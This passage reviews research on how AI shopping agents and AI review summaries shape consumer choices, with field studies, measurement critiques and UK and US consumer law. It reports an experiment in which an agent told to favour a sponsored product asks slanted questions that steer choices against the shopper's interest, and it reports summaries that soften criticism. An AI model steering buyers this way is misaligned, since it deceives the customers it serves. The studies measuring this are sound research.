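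Häubl and Murray also found that the effect can continue into later choices that people make without the tool. This fits Kivetz and Simonson's finding that people kept favouring the feature they had been able to compare in earlier choices. If the buyer later opens the product pages herself, she may still look for lug depth first.

The inclusion effect also complicates experiments with complete reports. Adding 30 missing features to a report may lead buyers to give weight to features they would otherwise have sensibly ignored, so a complete report is not a perfectly neutral baseline.

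An agent can have a similar influence through its questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. The model that made the final choice picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases when the agent asked a neutral question, and in 70% when the question was designed to favour that product. In another version, the agent had only a mild prompt to favour the sponsored product. It nearly always asked about both features that separated the products, and none of the choices changed. The harm therefore seems to depend on which questions the agent asks, and a commercial incentive alone may not be enough to cause it.

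### Why a higher intention to buy doesn't show a worse choice

None of the changes in purchase intent described above shows by itself that people chose badly. When the share of people who would buy a headlamp rises from 52% to 84%, the headlamp may suit some of the extra buyers very well.

Suppose the summary adds 32 buyers per 100 people and deters nobody. The trade-off is the same as for a shopper who can either trust an agent or walk away. If a bad purchase harms a buyer as much as a good one benefits them, the summary helps people on average as long as the product suits more than half of the extra buyers. If the harm is three times the benefit, the product has to suit more than three-quarters of them.

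Alessa and colleagues' participants probably gained a false impression, since the summaries were more positive than the reviews. But one bad review is weak evidence about a product, and the experiment did not establish which headlamps would have suited which people. The same problem applies to negative summaries, because someone who rejects a camera after reading a harsh summary may have avoided a bad camera or missed a good one.

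To show that choices got worse, researchers need a measure other than willingness to buy. The simplest way is to set a task with a right answer, as Spatharioti and colleagues did in their experiment on false figures. When the choice is a matter of taste, researchers could ask people what they want before they see any summary, then check how well their choice matches. They could also give a separate group complete, neutral descriptions and compare what the two groups choose. Following up after people have used the product would be better still, because preferences stated beforehand may be incomplete.

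*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows how much information such a score can add. The sponsored product was the best option for the simulated shopper in 16 of the 40 cases. With the neutral question, the model chose it in 16 cases (40%), which could have been the same 16. With the targeted question, the model chose it in all 16 cases where it was best and in 12 where another product would have been better. A count of sponsored choices would not separate the 12 harmful choices from the 16 good ones. The exact numbers depend on the simulated shoppers' preferences, but the same method would work with people.

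Salvi and colleagues tried to measure how much people valued their choices by offering them a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasive conditions. The researchers conclude that persuasion produced real conviction, and that most people stood by their choice.

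However, a glowing description can convince someone that they want a book before they have read it, even if the book is a poor match for them. The measure may also have been too insensitive to detect a loss. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet most participants in every condition preferred a dollar, so many of them can't have valued any of the books very highly.

The random assignment of sponsorship allows another estimate of how many choices changed. The book a reader would have liked best should have been sponsored only about 20% of the time, but 61% of people in the persuasive chat chose a sponsored one. At least 41% therefore seem to have taken a book that wasn't their best match. The loss to each of them may have been small, because all the books on display had come up in a search for what the reader wanted. Asking participants a month later whether they had read and enjoyed the book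 would give a better idea of its size.

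## Evidence from real shops and booking sites

Shops and booking sites can observe real purchases by far more people than a laboratory can recruit, and can follow those buyers for months. But they rarely know what each customer needed, so they usually cannot tell whether a customer chose the right item. Also, most published field studies are about summaries of customer reviews for one item, and few are about an agent's report on several items.

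### Car buyers who read balanced or positive-only summaries

Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, ran an experiment on a car-sales platform in Asia where the average car costs about $62,000. Between November 2024 and August 2025, they randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups. One group saw no review summary. The other six saw a summary of either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, which was unlabeled, labeled "AI-Generated" or labeled "Human Editor-Generated". One balanced summary praised a car's spacious interior but warned that it was expensive to maintain and hard to park.

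| Summary | Label | Appointment rate | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Positive only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Positive only | Human | 2.70% | 110 |
| Positive only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

Each group had between 21,153 and 22,571 users and about 70,000 pairs of user and car. The appointment rate is the share of cars viewed for which the user asked to consult a dealer.

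Adding the AI label to a balanced summary raised the dealer appointment rate from 2.51% to 2.97% but lowered car purchases from 70 to 38. Both differences are statistically significant. Dealers sold about 1.8 cars per 100 appointments instead of 4. The exact size of the drop in purchases is uncertain because purchases were rare and the seven groups allow 21 pairwise comparisons.

Choi and colleagues suggest that people believe an AI has processed many reviews, which makes both the strengths and the weaknesses more credible. Credible strengths make a car worth visiting the dealer to see. When the buyer has to commit $62,000, the credible weaknesses weigh more, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. The researchers support this explanation with their finding that the label's effects in both directions were stronger for cars with higher ratings and more reviews.

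The results for positive-only summaries fit this explanation only partly. These summaries contain no weaknesses for the label to amplify, and purchases were about the same with the AI label as without it (87 and 85). But if the label makes strengths more credible, it should have increased appointments, and the appointment rate instead fell from 2.70% to 2.47%. The researchers did not measure how credible users found the summaries.

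The same table gives some evidence on omissions, since a positive-only summary leaves out every weakness. Without an AI label, omitting the weaknesses raised the appointment rate from 2.51% to 2.70%. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, which could easily be chance. With the label, purchases rose from 38 to 87. Buyers who knew that an AI had written the summary do not seem to have inferred much from the lack of weaknesses in it.

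Choi and colleagues conclude that laws requiring AI labels could hurt platforms. The purchase data can't establish whether such labels would hurt buyers, because the data don't show whether the rejected cars would have suited the people who turned them down.

### Hotel summaries that are more positive than the reviews

In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 guest reviews of the same hotels. They scored the sentiment of each text from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) and compared each summary's score with the average score of that hotel's reviews. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71, a gap of 0.23.

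The gap was as large as 0.45 for low-quality hotels. It peaked at hotels with about 2.5 to 3 stars, shrank towards zero at five stars, and was larger for hotels with few reviews. If the summaries do soften criticism in this way, they make poor hotels look more like good ones, and they are least reliable for the hotels that travellers have the least other information about.

A gap of 0.23 doesn't mean that the summaries are 23% more positive, or that 23% of them are wrong. The whole scale is two points long, so the gap is a little over a tenth of it. The researchers used VADER, a program that gives each word a positive or negative value from a dictionary, adjusts for words such as "not" and "very", and adds the values up. If the total is $v$, VADER's standard overall score is

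$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2+15}}$$

This formula makes the score sensitive to length. A mildly favourable review with a total of 4 scores 0.72. Three such reviews pasted together have a total of 12 and score 0.95, although each is only mildly favourable.

A summary that contains more opinion words than a typical review would therefore look inflated even if its balance of praise and criticism were accurate. The same arithmetic makes the gap larger for middling hotels, because tripling the total raises a score of 0.40 to 0.80 but a score of 0.90 only to 0.99. Some of the inflation may well be real, since the effect of length doesn't obviously explain why the gap is larger for hotels with few reviews. A better test would be to check whether the summary mentions a complaint that, say, a fifth of guests make.

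Some sites don't generate summaries when reviews provide too little information. PhocusWire, a travel trade publication, reports that Booking.com focuses its summaries on properties with at least 15 written reviews from the past three years. Google told the same publication that it won't generate a summary on Maps unless it finds a consistent theme in the reviews.

Overly positive summaries changed people's willingness to buy in the laboratory, but Quan and Shen had no data on bookings, so they could not test whether the more positive text changed where people stayed.

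### Amazon sales before and after AI summaries

Amazon began adding AI summaries of reviews to product pages in August 2023. In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang collected 48,019 monthly records on 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024. About 40% of the products received summaries during that period.

Sales can change for many other reasons, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences:

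$$\text{effect}=(\text{change in sales with summaries})-(\text{change in sales without them})$$

Suppose monthly sales of products with summaries rise from 100 to 130, while monthly sales of products without them rise from 100 to 112. The method assumes that 12 of the 30 extra sales would have happened anyway and attributes the other 18 to the summaries.

Wang and Wang estimated an effect of 0.145 on a logarithmic scale, or about 16% more sales. The effect was larger for search products (about 18%), whose features buyers can judge before purchase, than for experience products (about 10%), which buyers have to try.

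The calculation assumes that without the summaries, sales of both groups would have followed parallel paths. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups' trends before August, which supports this assumption. But Amazon chose which products got summaries, probably not at random. The months after August include Black Friday and Christmas, so if Amazon favoured products that sell well as gifts, their sales would have grown faster even without the summaries. However, a seasonal rise in demand should also have brought more visitors, and the number of clicks on the products did not change significantly.

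The two groups also compete with each other. If each sells 100 items and five buyers then switch to a product with a summary, one group sells 105 and the other 95. The method measures this as a gain of ten, although total sales haven't changed. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Wang and Wang estimated them from each product's sales rank.

A randomized test at another large online shop found a much smaller effect. According to *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025), adding summaries to the pages of 493,208 products for three weeks raised the add-to-cart rate by 0.3% and the purchase rate by 0.5%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the shops and the summaries differ. But the main doubts about the Amazon estimate don't apply to a randomized test, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to how such summaries affect sales.

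### Why a sale is weak evidence of a good choice

In the boots example, a customer with wide feet buys one pair whether or not the agent mentions width, so the shop records one sale, at either $140 or $150. If the shop looks only at sales, a report that leads her to buy the narrow pair seems almost as good as one that leads her to buy the right pair.

Clicks are even harder to interpret. A buyer may click less because the summary contained all she needed, or because it left out the feature that would have made her look further. She may click more because she is interested or because she is confused.

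Data from after the purchase would be more informative, though each kind has gaps:

| Data | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Returns, with reasons | Boots that pinch or leak | Buyers who keep a bad pair to avoid the trouble |
| Complaints | Features that the agent promised and the boots lack | Features that nobody mentioned |
| Later ratings | How well the boots did in use | Buyers who never write a review |

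Complaints will tend to reveal invented features more readily than omissions. A buyer whose "waterproof" boots leak knows that the agent was wrong, but if the agent didn't mention that the boots run narrow, she may think they pinch because of her feet.

A serious fault that affects few people can also be hard to see in an average. Suppose 5% of customers have wide feet, and a line about width in the summary would cut their return rate from 60% to 20%. The shop's overall return rate would fall by only two percentage points. To see the effect clearly, the shop would have to add the line for a random half of its customers and count the returns marked "too narrow".

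### Studies that use returns and ratings

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tracked returns for a year after purchase in randomized experiments at a large international online retailer. In one experiment in December 2023, 4.8 million shoppers viewed pages for about 45,000 products. Half saw the usual page, and half saw an AI-written description above any existing text. The AI descriptions raised sales by 2.1%, lowered the return rate by 3.9%, and had no significant effect on ratings.

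Misleading descriptions should have increased returns, so this result is the best sign in the field data that AI text can help people choose. But nearly half of the retailer's own products had little or no written description before the experiment, so it mostly shows that an AI description is better than almost nothing. It can't show how much better a complete and accurate description would have been.

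Returns were also an insensitive measure in this experiment. As Fang and colleagues acknowledge, dissatisfied buyers may keep a product if returning it is too much trouble. The average buyer spent less than $12, and few people would send a $12 purchase back across a border. Return rates also cover only buyers, and the AI text changed who bought. In a separate test of AI-written marketing messages, returns fell by 11.4%, even though only about 40% of the treatment group received them. A change in who bought could explain that drop at least as well as better choices could.

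The same retailer tested a chatbot that answered questions before purchase, on 44,614 customers. Sales were 16.3% higher than among customers who got an automatic notice that no help was available. The share of positive ratings rose by 4.5%, which was borderline significant, and returns did not change significantly. The retailer withheld the transcripts for privacy reasons, so the researchers couldn't check whether customers who received false answers returned more purchases.

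Ratings posted after a site introduces AI summaries are harder to interpret than they seem. *The Effect of Review Summary*, by Cheng, Gao and colleagues, compared reviews of 619 hotels on TripAdvisor, which introduced AI summaries in November 2023, with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had none. Afterwards, the average TripAdvisor rating rose by 0.056 points on a five-point scale relative to Expedia, and the number of reviews fell by about 18%. The drop was mainly in strongly negative reviews.

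The researchers proposed that the summaries had made some guests feel they didn't need to write a review, and had led others to imitate the summary's positive tone. If so, guests were no happier than before. Very few guests would have to stop writing reviews to produce such a change. For example, if 90 guests give an average of 4.5 stars and ten give one star, the mean is 4.15. If two of the ten don't write a review, it rises to 4.21.

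In their second paper, *"Word-of-AI" and Matching Quality*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) again found higher ratings after the summaries appeared, but took them as a sign that guests were choosing hotels that suited them better. This time they reported no evidence of imitation, and pointed to improved hotel performance and to reviews that expressed more certainty. Both explanations are plausible, and a hotel could distinguish between them by surveying a random sample of guests, including those who don't write reviews.

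The pattern may not hold for other goods either. In *Amplifying or Muting?*, Sun and Tong (2026) studied women's sweaters on Amazon and found that AI summaries increased the number of later reviews but had no significant effect on ratings.

### What British law requires

Under Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a misleading claim or omission is unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so a regulator doesn't need to show that a particular buyer chose badly. Researchers can test nearly the same thing by replaying a choice with complete descriptions to see whether the decision changes.

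The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, distinguishes false information from omissions in its *Unfair commercial practices guidance*. One section of the Act covers false or misleading information and deceptive overall presentation, which could include biased emphasis. Another covers omitting material information or providing it unclearly, obscurely or too late. A shop's AI assistant would fall under the first section if it called leaky boots waterproof, and could fall under the second if it mentioned a narrow fit only at the end of a long paragraph.

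The rule is stricter for an invitation to purchase, which is broadly an offer with enough detail for someone to decide whether to buy. The law lists information that such an offer must contain, and leaving any of it out is unfair whether or not the omission would change a buyer's decision. The list includes how the customer can pay, how the product will arrive and what cancellation rights apply, according to the CMA's short guide *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*.

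In its guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), the CMA treats a business as responsible for what its AI agent says and leaves out, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA also expects the business to have someone with suitable experience review the agent's answers regularly, and to act quickly if, for example, the agent keeps giving wrong product features. A business that breaks the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

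In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service uses an agent similar to those in CoShop to ask customers what they want, then recommends the cheapest matching deals. The service should disclose how much of the market the agent searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers, and the results should match the customer's criteria. If the boot buyer had asked such a service for a wide fit, recommending a narrow pair would itself be a fault.

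The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it indicates how the CMA is likely to use its powers.

### The American test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no equivalent rulebook for shopping agents. Its general test, from a policy statement it sent to Congress (FTC, 1983), is whether a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

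None of the three parts requires intent to deceive, so an AI agent's accidental error could count as deception. If a seller aims a message at a particular group, the FTC judges it from that group's point of view. A report written for someone who has said she has wide feet might therefore have to meet a higher standard than a general product page.

The FTC treats false claims more strictly than omissions. It presumes that an explicit claim is material, because a business would be unlikely to make it if buyers didn't care. An omission is deceptive only if the missing information was needed to stop a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation from misleading people. The FTC says that leaving out information isn't always deceptive, even if it would have helped consumers.

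An agent that calls a narrow boot "a comfortable fit for any foot" and doesn't mention its width has probably made a misleading omission. The case is much weaker if the agent gives only the price and lug depth of each pair, although a buyer with wide feet may end up with the same painful boots. The FTC would also ask how important the missing fact was and whether buyers could find it elsewhere. It presumes that information about safety, cost or a product's central characteristics is material.

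A general warning that AI can make mistakes may not protect the seller. The FTC says that routine disclaimers may not correct a deceptive message. Accurate text below a false headline may not correct it either, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration or honestly held opinions, so calling a boot "the best" would be harder to challenge than calling it waterproof.

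Quan and Shen argue that TripAdvisor's summaries may meet this test. Their sentiment scores bear on the first part, whether the text is likely to mislead. To show that the difference is material, they would need evidence that travellers would have booked other hotels if they had read more accurate summaries.

### Who answers for an independent assistant

The 1983 statement is about sellers and advertisers, and it predates software that recommends other companies' goods. British law may reach further, since the law firm Reed Smith reads the CMA's guidance as covering businesses that promote products, for instance by providing information on a website, even if they don't sell to consumers themselves.

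In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published alongside its guidance, the CMA says that an agent that misleads people or steers them against their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. It also says that a personal shopping agent should have safeguards, including clear liability when the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

A buyer who relied on ChatGPT or Gemini and ordered from an unrelated shop may have no claim against the shop for the agent's mistake, because the shop may have described the boots correctly on its own page. Downes adds that it isn't yet known whether British card protections, which can let a buyer recover money from the card provider, would apply to purchases made on an AI's recommendation.
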